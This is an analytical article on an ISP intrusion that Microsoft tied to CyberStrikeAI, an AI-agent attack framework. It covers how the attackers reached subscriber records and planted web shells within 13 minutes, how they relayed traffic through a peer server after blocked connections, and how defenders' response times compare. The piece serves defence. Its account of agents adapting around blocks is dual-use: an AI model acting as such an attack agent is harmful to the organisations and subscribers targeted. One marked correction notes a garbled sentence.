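# What the 13-minute CyberStrikeAI intrusion at an internet provider means for detection and response

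## What happened at the internet provider

On 1 December 2026 Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet service provider. About seven minutes after the first attacker command that investigators could reconstruct, the attackers were querying the provider's subscriber records. Within 13 minutes they had planted remote-control scripts on three more servers. Microsoft linked the operation to CyberStrikeAI, a platform that uses artificial intelligence to probe networks for weaknesses and was built for authorised testing. The case raises the question of what defenders can detect and stop within a quarter of an hour, and what they need to have in place before an attack begins.

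The case became public when Maniath and Jasmin (2026) published Microsoft's reconstruction in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*. The press accounts all draw on that post. Microsoft did not name the provider, so outsiders cannot compare Microsoft's account with the victim's.

### From a web application to the subscriber records

The attackers came in through a custom PHP application on an internet-facing Linux server, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), a detailed summary of Microsoft's post. PHP is a programming language for websites, and its programs run on the server to produce the pages visitors request. The attackers used the application to gain command execution, meaning they could run operating-system commands of their choice on the server. Such commands normally run with the application's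 permissions, so an attacker doesn't need an administrator's password to read the files the application uses.

The attackers first ran commands to identify what kind of machine they were on, which account they were using, what restrictions applied to PHP and which application files mattered. They then targeted the parts of the application that handled database access "rather than broad host discovery", in Microsoft's words, quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Cataloguing everything on a machine takes time and creates activity that defenders can detect. These attackers skipped most of that, which probably helps explain how they reached customer data so early.

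The attackers needed the application's secrets. A secret is anything that gives system access to whoever knows or holds it, such as a password, an API key (which one program presents to another), an SSH key (which allows remote login to a server) or a token. ThreatRoundup reports that the attackers read the application's security settings, its routines for decoding stored credentials and its database connection strings, which hold the details the application uses to reach its database, often including the login.

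A website has to log in to its database with nobody present to type a password, so it must be able to recover the password by itself. Encoding the password therefore protects it only from someone who cannot also read the code that decodes it, and these attackers could read both the encoded password and the decoding routines.

The attackers did not need their own database program either, at least at first, because the application already contained a database helper, the code it normally uses to send queries. They ran that helper with the recovered credentials to query subscriber records on another machine. The queries therefore came from a server that had a legitimate reason to contact the database, and they used a valid login.

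Some logins failed before others succeeded. Once inside the database, the attackers read how its tables were arranged, counted records, looked at samples and then joined details about subscribers across several sets of service records, as The Hacker News recounts. By about minute seven they were querying records that contained:

- telephone numbers
- account identifiers
- names
- addresses
- connection locations
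- network identifiers associated with subscribers' equipment

Together, these fields could link a named person to an address, a phone number and a particular device on the provider's network. Few organisations other than an internet provider can make that last link. Neither The Hacker News nor ThreatRoundup lists passwords or payment details among the data.

Both outlets report Microsoft as saying that the attackers queried the records. Running a query ordinarily returns the results, so the provider should assume that the attackers saw what they asked for. No public figure shows whether they took a sample of the subscriber records or all of them.

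### Three more servers and a way out

While still collecting data, the attackers spread to peer servers, which are other servers in the same organisation that the first compromised machine can reach. *13 minuti per bucare un ISP* (Fadda, 2026) describes the ones in this case as other nodes of the provider's infrastructure. The first server's configuration files pointed to web services on some of these machines. The attackers sent test requests to these services and found a peer application with an upload handler, the part of a website that accepts files from users.

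The attackers used the upload handler to plant web shells, which are scripts that let an attacker run commands on a web server by sending it web requests. Wadner's *A Network Analysis of a Website Compromise* classes web shells as remote-access tools that work over ordinary HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. The commands therefore travel in the same form as normal visits to the site. Once a shell is in place, the attacker also no longer depends on the flaw that opened the first server. The attackers reused the upload path that had worked, and within 13 minutes they had PHP web shells on three peer servers.

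The attackers then turned to native executables, which are compiled programs that the operating system runs directly, without PHP. Neither outlet explains why, but the attackers may have wanted to avoid the restrictions on PHP, which they had checked at the start of the intrusion and which don't apply to compiled programs.

The attackers also tried to get the compromised servers to open connections to the internet. These outbound connections have harmless uses, such as fetching software updates, but attackers use them to keep control of a machine and to carry data away. The direct attempts failed. It is unclear from the press accounts whether a firewall rule blocked them or the servers had no route to the internet.

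One of the peers did have a working route. The attackers turned it into an internal relay, a compromised server that forwards traffic for others that cannot reach the attacker directly. Microsoft says they built the relay "within minutes" of the failure. The provider's network evidently kept some of its servers from connecting to the attackers' address, but the attackers needed only one peer that could connect to get around that.

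According to The Hacker News, data collection, expansion to peers and the relay setup overlapped. A defender who responded only to the database queries would have left the other activities running.

The published accounts support only two fixed times, about minute 7 for the subscriber records and minute 13 for the web shells, both counted from the first recovered command. Fadda places the web shells, the executables and the relay all inside the 13 minutes, but the sentence quoted from Microsoft ties the 13 minutes only to the web shells on the three peers and gives no time for the relay. ThreatRoundup puts the whole chain, from the first server to the relay, "within a few hours".

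### What is not public

Several basic facts are missing besides the provider's name. Microsoft has not identified the attacker or, according to ThreatRoundup, connected them to any group it tracks. There is also no public description of the flaw that gave the attacker command execution, and ThreatRoundup notes that Microsoft named no CVE, the catalogue number given to publicly known vulnerabilities. A missing CVE is unsurprising for a custom application. The catalogue mostly covers widely used software, and a flaw in code written for one company may never get an entry. Without an entry, other providers cannot look up a patch and conclude that they are safe.

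The date of the intrusion is not public either. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion in December 2026. The Hacker News reported on 2 December that, within the past month, the attackers had replaced CyberStrikeAI on their server with a version of ARTEX, a similar framework. The compromised machines had contacted that server while CyberStrikeAI was still on it, so the intrusion probably took place before the end of November. CyberStrikeAI became available as open-source software only in late 2025, according to *Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026). Any date in that range would fit. The later part of 2026 seems likelier to me than the earlier part, but the evidence can't settle it.

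[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read only "Anything between those two dates would fit."]

It is also unclear how the intrusion ended. Faisal writes that the operation took a few hours "from first contact to containment". Containment means stopping an intrusion from spreading, for example by isolating a server or disabling an account. ThreatRoundup gives the same few hours as the length of the attackers' activity, and neither it nor The Hacker News mentions containment. It is safer to read the few hours as the length of the recorded activity. The provider may have cut the attackers off, or they may have finished what they set out to do.

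### CyberStrikeAI and the console

CyberStrikeAI automates parts of penetration testing, which means trying to break into a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It uses AI agents, programs in which a language model picks a step, runs a tool, reads the result and picks the next step. ThreatRoundup lists functions for agent planning, web shell management, and command and control, which means sending instructions to compromised machines. Criminals need much the same functions as authorized testers, and anyone with a copy of the software can run it on their own server. The security company ThreatBook acquired the project in late September 2026 and has since discontinued it.

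The evidence linking CyberStrikeAI to the intrusion is that the compromised servers had communicated with an internet address and an associated domain where the web interface was a CyberStrikeAI console, the screen from which an operator runs the platform. This is good evidence that the attackers had their own working copy, but weaker evidence that they used it for any single step, since a server can host several tools and a person can also type commands. Microsoft likewise said that the link "doesn't show how each action was performed".

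Fadda also reports that the tool's developer has ties to China's Ministry of State Security. Even if that is right, it does not identify the intruder, because anyone could have downloaded the open-source software.

### CISA's warning about the wider group of tools

CyberStrikeAI is one of several such tools that attackers have. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about these tools, dated 30 November 2026, with contributions from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Subscribers received it the next morning, hours before Microsoft published its post. The alert does not mention the internet provider.

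CISA uses the term "agentic offensive framework" for software in which language-model agents automate stages of an attack. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI as examples. By November 2026, CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations. Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

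CISA's main finding is that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. Attackers can go after more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) similarly describes established hacking groups using ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as reconnaissance and attacks on credentials. Greig quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX also lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once.

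The intrusion at the provider supports the first half of CISA's finding. Defenders knew about flawed web applications, readable passwords, web shells and relays long before language models, and Microsoft called the techniques "largely familiar". CISA's alert includes no measurements of speed, while Microsoft reported two timings from one network.

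## How much time the defenders had

The provider's defenders had about seven minutes to protect the subscriber records and at most 13 to keep the attackers off three more servers. A team that investigates every alert by hand would probably have missed both deadlines. Comparing these figures with a security team's own times or with other attacks requires some care.

### What the 7 and 13 minutes measure

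Both times are measured from the first recovered command. Microsoft relied on endpoint telemetry, according to Nexo Causal's *Microsoft descreve invasão a provedor de internet com apoio de IA* (2026), which relays BleepingComputer's coverage. Endpoint telemetry is the record that monitoring software keeps of commands, processes and file changes on a machine, so such software was probably recording the attack as it happened. It is not publicly known whether anyone at the provider received an alert.

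The attack probably began before the first recovered command. Before the attackers could run anything, they had to find the web application, find a flaw in it and work out how to exploit it. That may have taken minutes or weeks, and the public timeline covers none of it. They may also have run earlier commands that left no trace.

The defenders may have had more than seven minutes, because probing a website usually leaves entries in its logs. The extra time may not have helped much, since automated scanners probe public websites all day and few organisations would take a server offline because of one more odd request. A web application running operating-system commands for a stranger is a much stronger sign of an intrusion, so it is reasonable to measure the defenders' time from the first such command.

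The seven-minute figure is the approximate time of one event. All three web shells were in place by minute 13, but the public accounts don't give a time for each, and the first may have been installed several minutes earlier. To keep the attackers off every other server, the defenders would have had to act before that first shell was installed.

The attackers had the database password by minute seven at the latest, when they used it to run the query. Disconnecting the server at minute six would have blocked that route to the subscriber records, but the defender would still have had to replace the password.

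The attackers were already inside the provider at minute zero, but some headlines, including Faisal's and Fadda's, give 13 minutes as the time it took to break in. Someone who read only those headlines might conclude that a response at minute 12 would have been in time, when by then the attackers had been querying subscriber records for about five minutes. Faisal also describes the seven minutes as the time between first access and reaching customer data, but nobody has published the time of first access. The Hacker News headline is more accurate because it ties the 13 minutes to the three peer servers.

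The attack continued past both deadlines, and the recorded activity lasted a few hours. A defender who stepped in at minute 30 would have been too late to stop the first query and the three web shells, but could still have prevented most of what followed.

### Adding up a response

Response time runs from the first malicious action to effective containment. It has four parts:

- detection, until software or a person notices the action and raises an alert
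- triage, until somebody has looked at the alert and judged whether it is real
- decision, until somebody with the authority to act chooses what to do
- action, until the chosen step takes effect

A response prevents a particular harm only if its four parts together take less time than the attackers need to cause that harm. Security teams often report only one part, such as time to detect, which can be short even when the total is too long.

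Suppose a provider has decent monitoring and a busy security team. The figures below are invented, but none of them would embarrass the team.

| Step | Minutes taken | Minute at which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | 1 | 1 |
| The alert waits in a queue | 10 | 11 |
| An analyst investigates | 15 | 26 |
| A manager approves isolation | 5 | 31 |
| The server loses its network connections | 1 | 32 |

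The alert is still in the queue when the attackers query the subscriber records at minute seven. The analyst has been reading it for two minutes when the third web shell is in place at minute 13. Isolation comes at minute 32, 25 minutes after the query and 19 minutes after the third shell.

No single improvement would make this team fast enough. If analysts picked up every alert immediately, the total would fall to 22 minutes. If they skipped the investigation, which is the longest step, it would still be 17. The automated steps take only two of the 32 minutes, one to raise the alert and one to isolate the server. To isolate the server before the data query, the team would have to finish the queue, the investigation and the approval in less than five minutes combined. To isolate it before the third shell, the team would have less than 11.

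The real total would probably be higher than 32, because a late response involves more work. By minute 13 the attackers hold four servers, so isolating the first one no longer contains the intrusion. The analyst also has to find and isolate the other three.

If software isolated the server automatically, without waiting in a queue or for approval, an alert at minute one would lead to isolation at minute two. That is five minutes before the data query and 11 minutes before the third shell.

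This works only if the software detects the first command as malicious, because a fast automatic response is much less useful when detection comes late. If the software detects nothing until the database query, the same two-minute chain ends at minute nine. That is too late to prevent the query, but it cuts the querying short and leaves four minutes before the third shell. If it detects nothing until the third shell arrives, the chain ends at minute 15, after both deadlines.

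### Why an average response time misleads

Most teams summarise their response times as an average. An average can't tell them how often they would have beaten minute seven.

An average response time can hide how often a team responds soon enough. For example, two teams could both average 12 minutes. The first takes 12 minutes every time, so it always beats the 13-minute deadline but never the seven-minute one. The second takes two minutes in nine cases out of ten, because its automatic isolation works, and 102 minutes in the tenth, because the automation misses something and the alert waits for a person. The second team beats both deadlines nine times out of ten, which makes it far better for a company whose main worry is its customer records.

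A median, the time that half of all responses beat, is a little more informative but still leaves out the spread. To get from a median to a chance of success, one has to assume something about how the times vary. A simple assumption is that they follow an exponential distribution, in which an unresolved alert has the same chance of resolution in every minute that passes. If the median is m minutes, the share of responses finished by minute t is then

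1 − 2^(−t/m)

With a median of 30 minutes and a deadline of seven, for example, 2^(−7/30) is about 0.85, so 15% of responses are in time.

| Median response time | Beat minute 7 | Beat minute 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15% | 26% |
| 5 minutes | 62% | 84% |

Under this assumption, a team with a median of five minutes misses a seven-minute deadline almost four times in ten. To beat minute seven in nine cases out of ten, it would need a median of about two minutes. To beat minute 13 as often, it would need a median of just under four.

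Real response times don't follow this curve exactly. The curve includes a few almost instant responses, but no analyst reads an alert, checks it and gets approval in 20 seconds, so 15% is probably too high for a team that does everything by hand. The curve also doesn't account for when an alert arrives, and one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may wait until Monday. Automated teams tend to have a cluster of fast times where the automation worked and a cluster of slow times where it didn't, rather than one smooth spread.

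A team can avoid these assumptions by working out what share of last year's serious alerts, or of a series of exercises, ended in containment within seven minutes and what share within 13. It should time each one from the attacker's first action, because timing from the alert leaves out the time taken to detect the attack.

### How fast other intruders move

Several security companies publish yearly figures on the speed of attacks, and each sells products or services that seem more necessary when attacks are fast. CrowdStrike (2026) sells Falcon, a platform that detects and blocks attacks. ReliaQuest sells monitoring and automated response, and its *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) draws on incidents at its customers. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates break-ins for paying clients and publishes *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Unit 42 does similar work as part of Palo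 Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and security software. SecurityBrief UK's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks now steal data in 72 minutes* (2026) reports Unit 42's results.

Not all the companies measure the same interval. Breakout time, which CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest both use, is the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another system.

| Source | Cases from 2025 | What the clock measures | Typical case | Fastest case |
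|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Intrusions by criminals, number not stated | Breakout time | Average 29 minutes | 27 seconds |
| CrowdStrike | One intrusion | First access to start of data theft | Not stated | Within 4 minutes |
| ReliaQuest | Customer incidents, in the thousands | Breakout time | Average 34 minutes | 4 minutes |
| ReliaQuest | Customer incidents, in the thousands | First access to data theft | Not stated | 6 minutes |
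| SecurityBrief UK, on Unit 42 | More than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries | First access to data theft | Not stated | 72 minutes (see below) |
| Mandiant | Cases where one group passed its access to another | First access to hand-over | Median 22 seconds | Not stated |
| Mandiant | Mandiant's investigations | Break-in to discovery | Median 14 days | Not stated |

The breakout averages are the closest match to the provider's 13 minutes, which is less than half of either average, but they measure a different interval. Breakout time runs from first access to the first new system reached. The 13 minutes start at the first recovered command, and first access may have come earlier, so the true breakout time could be longer. The 13 minutes also cover three new systems instead of one, which would make the true breakout time shorter. Nobody outside the investigation can say which effect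 is larger.

CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest agree fairly well on how breakout time has changed, but their percentages look further apart because they measure different things. CrowdStrike reports a 65% increase in speed over 2024, while ReliaQuest reports a 29% drop in time. CrowdStrike's latest average of 29 minutes therefore implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes, which is also ReliaQuest's figure for that year. As a drop in time, CrowdStrike's change is about 40%, compared with ReliaQuest's 29%.

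The record times deserve less weight than they usually get. A company that looks at thousands of intrusions will find a faster record than one that looks at a few dozen, even if typical attackers are equally quick in both groups. The fastest data theft ReliaQuest recorded took 4 hours 29 minutes in 2024 and 6 minutes in 2025, and a single case can produce a change that large.

Average breakout times include only intrusions in which the attacker spread beyond the first machine. If defenders stop an intrusion on that machine, it has no breakout time and can't be counted.

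Unit 42's figure of 72 minutes describes the fastest quarter of attacks rather than the single fastest one, according to *E81*, a security briefing on the same findings. The figure was 285 minutes a year earlier. *E81* adds that simulated attacks with AI help reached data theft in 25 minutes. At the provider, the attackers were querying records by about minute seven, but querying is not yet theft as Unit 42 defines it, and the public accounts don't give a time when data left the network.

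Mandiant's 22 seconds is the figure in the table least relevant to the provider. It measures the time between one criminal group getting into a network and a second group taking over to carry out the more damaging part of the attack, such as ransomware. The median gap was more than eight hours in 2022. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts such handoffs at 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. Teams triaging an alert for a minor infection used to have most of a working day before the more dangerous group arrived, but in these cases they no longer do.

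Microsoft's yearly report is vaguer. According to the company's summary of its *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), AI compresses parts of an attack "from days to seconds". Coker's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026) reports that finding credentials, moving between systems and removing data now take minutes instead of days. Neither claim can go in the table, because neither comes with a sample, a median or a definition of when timing starts and stops. Microsoft also sells security software, and its report urges defenders to invest in AI-based defences.

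In the same report, the share of incidents that began with an attack on a public-facing application rose from 15% in 2025 to 24% in 2026. The provider's intruders also got in by attacking a public-facing application. Coker thinks the rise is probably linked to attackers' use of AI to find vulnerabilities.

### How fast defenders respond

Figures for defenders' response times are scarcer than those for attackers' speed, and they vary widely. ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) reports an average containment time of four minutes for organisations that use AI and automation, and 16 hours for those that work by hand.

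If both numbers were right and applied to the provider, the choice would be easy. Sixteen hours is 960 minutes, more than 70 times the deadline for the three servers. But there are reasons to treat the comparison as advertising that may contain some truth:

- ReliaQuest sells the automation.
- It describes the 16 hours both as the average and as the most that manual work takes ("up to"), and these can't both be right unless every manual response takes the same time.
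- It does not define when the containment clock starts. If the clock starts at the alert, detection comes on top of the four minutes.
- Organisations that automate probably differ in other ways, such as having more staff and better records of what they own.

The figure for manual containment also rose unexpectedly. For 2024, ReliaQuest reported 6.3 hours without automation and as little as three minutes with it. If the figures are comparable, manual containment took two and a half times as long a year later. Teams may have had more alerts to handle, but a change in ReliaQuest's customers or method seems at least as likely to explain the increase.

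Even if the four-minute average is accurate, a team with that average will often take longer to contain an intrusion. ReliaQuest concludes that defenders can win, but the fastest breakout it cites also took four minutes, so an average response would only tie with that attacker. At the provider, containment four minutes after an alert at minute one would have come at minute five, two minutes before the data query. If the alert had come at minute four, containment would have come at minute eight, a minute after the query.

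Two other cases suggest that response times vary widely. Microsoft (2025) describes a ransomware attack that defenders stopped in under two minutes. In Microsoft's *Retail at risk* (2025), the company's incident responders found and removed web shells "within hours", which the company considered rapid. In both cases, Microsoft is describing its own successes. The retail case still shows what specialists consider quick when people do the work. By comparison, the internet provider's attackers planted three web shells in less than 15 minutes.

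The "1-10-60" rule, which Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* calls the industry's gold standard for a decade, allows one minute to detect an intrusion, 10 to investigate it and 60 to remedy it. A team that used the full allowance at the provider would have understood the intrusion at minute 11, four minutes after the first query and with only two minutes to act before the last web shell. It would have completed the remedy about an hour later.

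All of these figures come from companies that sell security services or from people repeating their figures. An independent survey of ordinary organisations might give quite different results, and would probably include more slow responses than these showcase examples do. It seems safe to say that people rarely contain an intrusion within seven minutes, but it is much less clear how often software does.

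### Whether 13 minutes is unusual

The attackers at the provider were fast, but others have been much faster. If we assume that breakout times are exponentially distributed, like the response times above, we can roughly estimate how many breakouts take 13 minutes or less. The share is about one in three: 36% with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, and 32% with ReliaQuest's average of 34. It could be higher if a few very slow cases pull the real averages up.

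Comparing the case with fast intrusions in which the attackers had no AI would be useful. But companies seldom reveal how attackers worked in their record cases, and attackers may have used AI even when no use is known. CrowdStrike credits AI with speeding up attacks in general, but it doesn't say that AI was behind the 27-second breakout. The previous record was 51 seconds, according to DeepSeaX's *Attackers Now Need Just 29 Minutes to Own Your Network*. The fastest breakout among ReliaQuest's customers in 2024 took 27 minutes, so a 13-minute breakout would have been a record for them that year, though about 15 times as long as CrowdStrike's 51-second record.

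Factors other than AI can explain such speeds. Feminella and Keyes (2026), in *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, attribute much of the acceleration to how attackers get in. In 47% of the incidents they studied, attackers had a highly privileged login from the start. Someone who already has an administrator's password can log in to the next machine without first gaining more privileges on the current one. An ordinary script can do that in seconds. Preparation also sped up the hand-overs that Mandiant measured.

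Conventional attacks on web-facing systems can look much slower, partly because they are timed to a later stage. Storm-1175, a criminal group that breaks in through such systems and then creates administrator accounts, often takes a few days to go from first access to stolen data and ransomware, and sometimes less than 24 hours. THE Journal's *Fast-Moving Ransomware, Router-Based Espionage Threats Target Education and Small-Office Organizations* (2026) quotes those times from a Microsoft warning. Ransomware comes near the end of an attack, so a group that takes a day to deploy it may still have reached its second server within minutes.

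The attackers' speed may be unusual because they were working inside software written for one company. A script written in advance can exploit a well-known product, because every copy works in much the same way. In a custom application, a person or a program has to read the code, work out how it stores its database password and find the part that sends queries. Seven minutes would be impressive for a person who had never seen the code, but language models read unfamiliar code quickly.

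The 13 minutes are counted from the first recovered command, and the attackers could have studied the application for days before that. The short time alone is therefore weak evidence that AI made the intrusion faster, but it is good evidence that defenders need to be ready for attacks this fast, whether a person or an AI carries them out.

### An intrusion that lasted 123 days

Other attackers take much longer. In May 2026 Microsoft's incident responders described an intrusion that had been running for 123 days when the victim called them in. The attackers entered through an IT services company that the victim trusted to manage its systems (Expert Insights, *Trusted IT Tools Were All Attackers Needed*, 2026). They then used HPE Operations Agent, a legitimate management program already running across the victim's network. Microsoft found no exploited vulnerabilities and no new kinds of malware.

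According to VPN Central's *Microsoft Warns Attackers Abused HPE Operations Agent in 123-Day Intrusion*, between days 9 and 14 the attackers installed components that captured passwords on the servers that handle logins for the whole network. Between days 24 and 32, they set up web-based access on internet-facing servers, including a web shell. The internet provider's attackers used the same kind of script to take over three servers within 13 minutes, whereas the attackers in the 123-day intrusion waited more than three weeks before relying on it.

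Two-minute automatic isolation would have made no difference on any of those days unless something had first raised an alert. Detection took up nearly all of the total response time, so cutting 10 minutes from a queue would not have mattered. Alerts for rapid bursts of commands would not have helped much either, because the attackers used an approved program with a valid digital signature, did a little at a time and logged in with real passwords.

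Catching intruders like these requires slower checks. Defenders can look for new components in the login system, which should change rarely, and for script files that no developer put on the web servers. They can compare what a management program does with what administrators asked it to do, and review which suppliers still have access. They also need old logs. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost its record of day 1 by about day 31, three months before the victim called in Microsoft's responders.

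Feminella and Keyes see the same split in ReliaQuest's incidents: some attackers break out in minutes and others stay for months. They argue that automation that follows a fixed script is too slow for the first group and too rigid to detect the second. ReliaQuest sells a more flexible kind of automation, so it has an interest in this argument, but Mandiant's figures also show that slow intrusions persist. The median time from break-in to discovery rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans who obtain remote IT jobs under false identities. For those two kinds of case the median was 122 days, according to Endigest, a service that summarises technical articles by machine, so an intrusion of 123 days is close to normal for patient attackers.

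The long intrusion also shows that a quick reaction achieves little if it is incomplete. According to Microsoft's timeline, the attackers returned on days 104 to 106, after an initial detection, through access they had set up earlier. They reactivated their footholds and installed more tools, and the victim didn't bring in Microsoft's responders for another 17 days.

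## Why blocked attempts did not stop the attackers

The provider's systems blocked the attackers several times. Database logins failed, and so did direct connections to the internet. The attackers worked out what had gone wrong and tried something slightly different.

### The retry loop

Microsoft found that when an action failed, the attackers read the result, changed one element and tried again, according to The Hacker News. That element might be an account, a port (the numbered channel on which a service accepts connections), the upload location or the route their traffic took.

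A failed attempt helps the attacker because different mistakes tend to produce different errors. When a database login fails, a wrong password usually gives a different message from a wrong database name, and no reply suggests that something is blocking the connection. Suppose an attacker has 10 possible accounts, 10 database names and 10 routes. Blind guessing could take up to 1,000 attempts, but if each error shows which element is wrong, 30 are enough. A person who takes a minute over each attempt would need half an hour, and software that takes five seconds would need two and a half minutes.

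Microsoft's examples fall into six areas. In the table, a parser is code that picks the useful parts out of a text, and a probe is a small program that tests how a service responds.

| Area | What went wrong | What the attackers did next | What is known about the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database access | Logins failed | Changed accounts, database service names and routes | Subscriber query at about minute 7 |
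| Data collection | No failure reported | Used each result to make the next query more specific | Subscriber query at about minute 7 |
| Internal discovery | A parser misread some entries | Repaired the parser and reused results across tasks | Nothing published |
| Tool development | A database probe needed adjusting | Changed its packet handling, time limit and output limit | Nothing published |
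| Spread to other servers | No known way to upload files | Sent test requests until they found an upload handler | Three web shells within 13 minutes |
| Communications | Direct outbound connections failed | Built a relay through a peer server | "Within minutes" of the failure |

Nobody has published how long each failure delayed the attackers. Any failed logins before the subscriber query must have happened in the first seven minutes, along with everything else the attackers did by then. The search for an upload handler and the three uploads took 13 minutes at most. Work on the parser and the probe could have taken seconds or an hour, because the only limit is the few hours of recorded activity.

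Some of these failures came from the parser, not the provider's defences. It mishandled differences in capitalisation and spacing, as well as entries that held several addresses. Such faults often produce no error message, just a list with some machines missing, so the operator or the software had to detect the error before fixing it.

The attackers also built their own client for managing network equipment and tested it against a simulated reply. Mistakes in such a test never reach the real equipment, so they leave no failed requests in its logs. Defenders who watch for failed requests will therefore see only some of the attackers' mistakes.

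### How a failed connection led to a relay

The relay is the clearest example of the loop. When the direct connections failed, the attackers got through by using a peer server that could connect to places the others couldn't, rather than by continuing to change the port or destination on the same servers.

Networks often contain such a peer because administrators tend to set firewall rules separately for each server or group of servers. One server may need to download updates or exchange data with a supplier, or somebody may have opened a route for an old project and never closed it. A failed connection from one machine is therefore weak evidence that its neighbours are blocked too, and the attackers had spread to three peers they could test from.

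Fadda writes that finding a detour like this normally takes manual analysis, but here it happened "almost instantly". That is a stronger claim than Microsoft's "within minutes". An administrator who already knew the network could also set up a relay in minutes, but these attackers had to find out which server could reach what.

A firewall between the provider and the internet would have refused a connection from one server and, a few minutes later, allowed one from another. The refused connection was the clearer warning, because the allowed one could easily pass for normal traffic, especially if the second server often contacts outside systems.

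### Treating a block as an alarm

A block that raises no alert gains only the time the attackers need to find another way, which at the provider was a few minutes. The same block is worth much more if somebody, or some automatic response, acts on it. Each retry also gives the defenders another chance to notice. If monitoring picks up only one failed attempt in ten, 20 failures still give an 88% chance of at least one alert:

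1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

This assumes that monitoring misses failures at random, which is optimistic. If nobody collects the database's logs, the defenders will miss all 20 failed logins for the same reason they missed the first.

Failed database logins may have been the provider's best early warning. An application logs in with a stored password that normally works. If its server suddenly fails to log in to several accounts, an administrator may have misconfigured it, but an intruder is a serious possibility. An alert at that point would have left less than seven minutes before the subscriber query, enough for automatic isolation but probably not for a manual response.

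The blocked outbound connections probably came after the subscriber query, since The Hacker News places the relay after it. An alert about them would have been too late to protect the first records. It could still have given the provider a reason to check the other servers and a few minutes before the attackers had a working relay.

Firewalls block unwanted traffic from the internet all day, so not every block needs an alert. It is rarer and more worrying when a firewall blocks a company's own web server from connecting to an unfamiliar address. A faulty update program can also cause this, so these alerts work best on servers whose normal connections the team already knows.

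Silent blocks still have some value. Without this one, the attackers would have had direct connections from every server and no need for a relay. The block forced them to do extra work inside the network, where defenders had another chance to spot them.

### Why isolating one server was not enough

Data collection, the spread to peers and the relay setup overlapped, and each gave the attackers something that would survive the loss of another.

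If the provider had isolated the first server at minute 14, the attackers would have lost the web application they came in through and its connection to the database. They would still have had the database password and web shells on three other servers. If any of those servers could also reach the database, the attackers could have resumed their queries from there.

Other single measures have similar gaps. Isolating the relay cuts off the servers that depend on it, but the attackers can look for another peer with a route to the internet, as they had just done. Changing the database password stops new logins with the old one but leaves the web shells in place.

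A partial response may help the attackers adapt. They tended to react to failures by changing something, so when one server stops responding, they could switch to another before the defenders have worked out how many there are.

Attackers also spread faster once a method works. These attackers had to search for the first upload path, but then they reused it. Including the search, they reached three servers in 13 minutes, or about one every four minutes. If a team isolates one server and investigates it thoroughly before looking for the next, the attackers could keep reaching new servers in the meantime.

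### Seven similar intrusions

Microsoft found similar behaviour in seven other intrusions. ThreatRoundup lists the victims:

- a government organisation
- a retailer
- a telecommunications and payments provider
- a national rail operator
- a business school
- a university
- a shared hosting provider, which runs many customers' websites on the same servers

The attackers got in through WebLogic (Oracle's system for running Java applications) in some attacks, and through Talend (which moves data between business systems) or applications built with Node.js or PHP in others. The retry pattern therefore doesn't depend on a quirk of the internet provider's custom application.

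From there the attackers moved towards login systems and business data. They tried to abuse the Windows service that issues digital certificates, requested credentials for cloud accounts and searched for gift-card records. They also sent data out through webhook and notification services, which programs normally use to exchange automatic messages. A company that uses such services may allow connections to them, so the attackers would have no block to get around.

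Across the seven cases, the attackers labelled tasks with identifiers in a similar way, wrote shell commands in a similar style, and quickly fixed whatever failed and tried again. Faisal adds that they used stolen credentials quickly and wrote tools for particular tasks. He gives no timings for these cases, so they can't show whether a 13-minute intrusion is typical.

Microsoft does not attribute the seven to one tool, operator or campaign, and it has not confirmed that CyberStrikeAI was behind any of them. Similar labels and commands are weak evidence of a common attacker, because the labels may come from shared software and two strangers who use the same language model may produce commands in a similar style. Investigators would suspect a single person if the same unusual labels appeared in work done by hand.

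Unrelated attackers share these tools. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how Storm-0940 used the ARTEX framework in an attack involving ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that Storm-3358, a group that attacks for money, was using ARTEX against financial organisations. The internet provider's attackers also switched to ARTEX, in a version called Hounded, but Microsoft says this doesn't by itself connect them to the framework's other users. Anywhere from one to eight groups could have carried out the eight intrusions.

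### Unit 42's campaign against government servers

Six weeks before Microsoft's post, Unit 42 published *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026), which describes attackers who used custom malware, web shells and advanced methods of stealing credentials. The attackers at the internet provider also targeted Linux servers, planted web shells and stole credentials.

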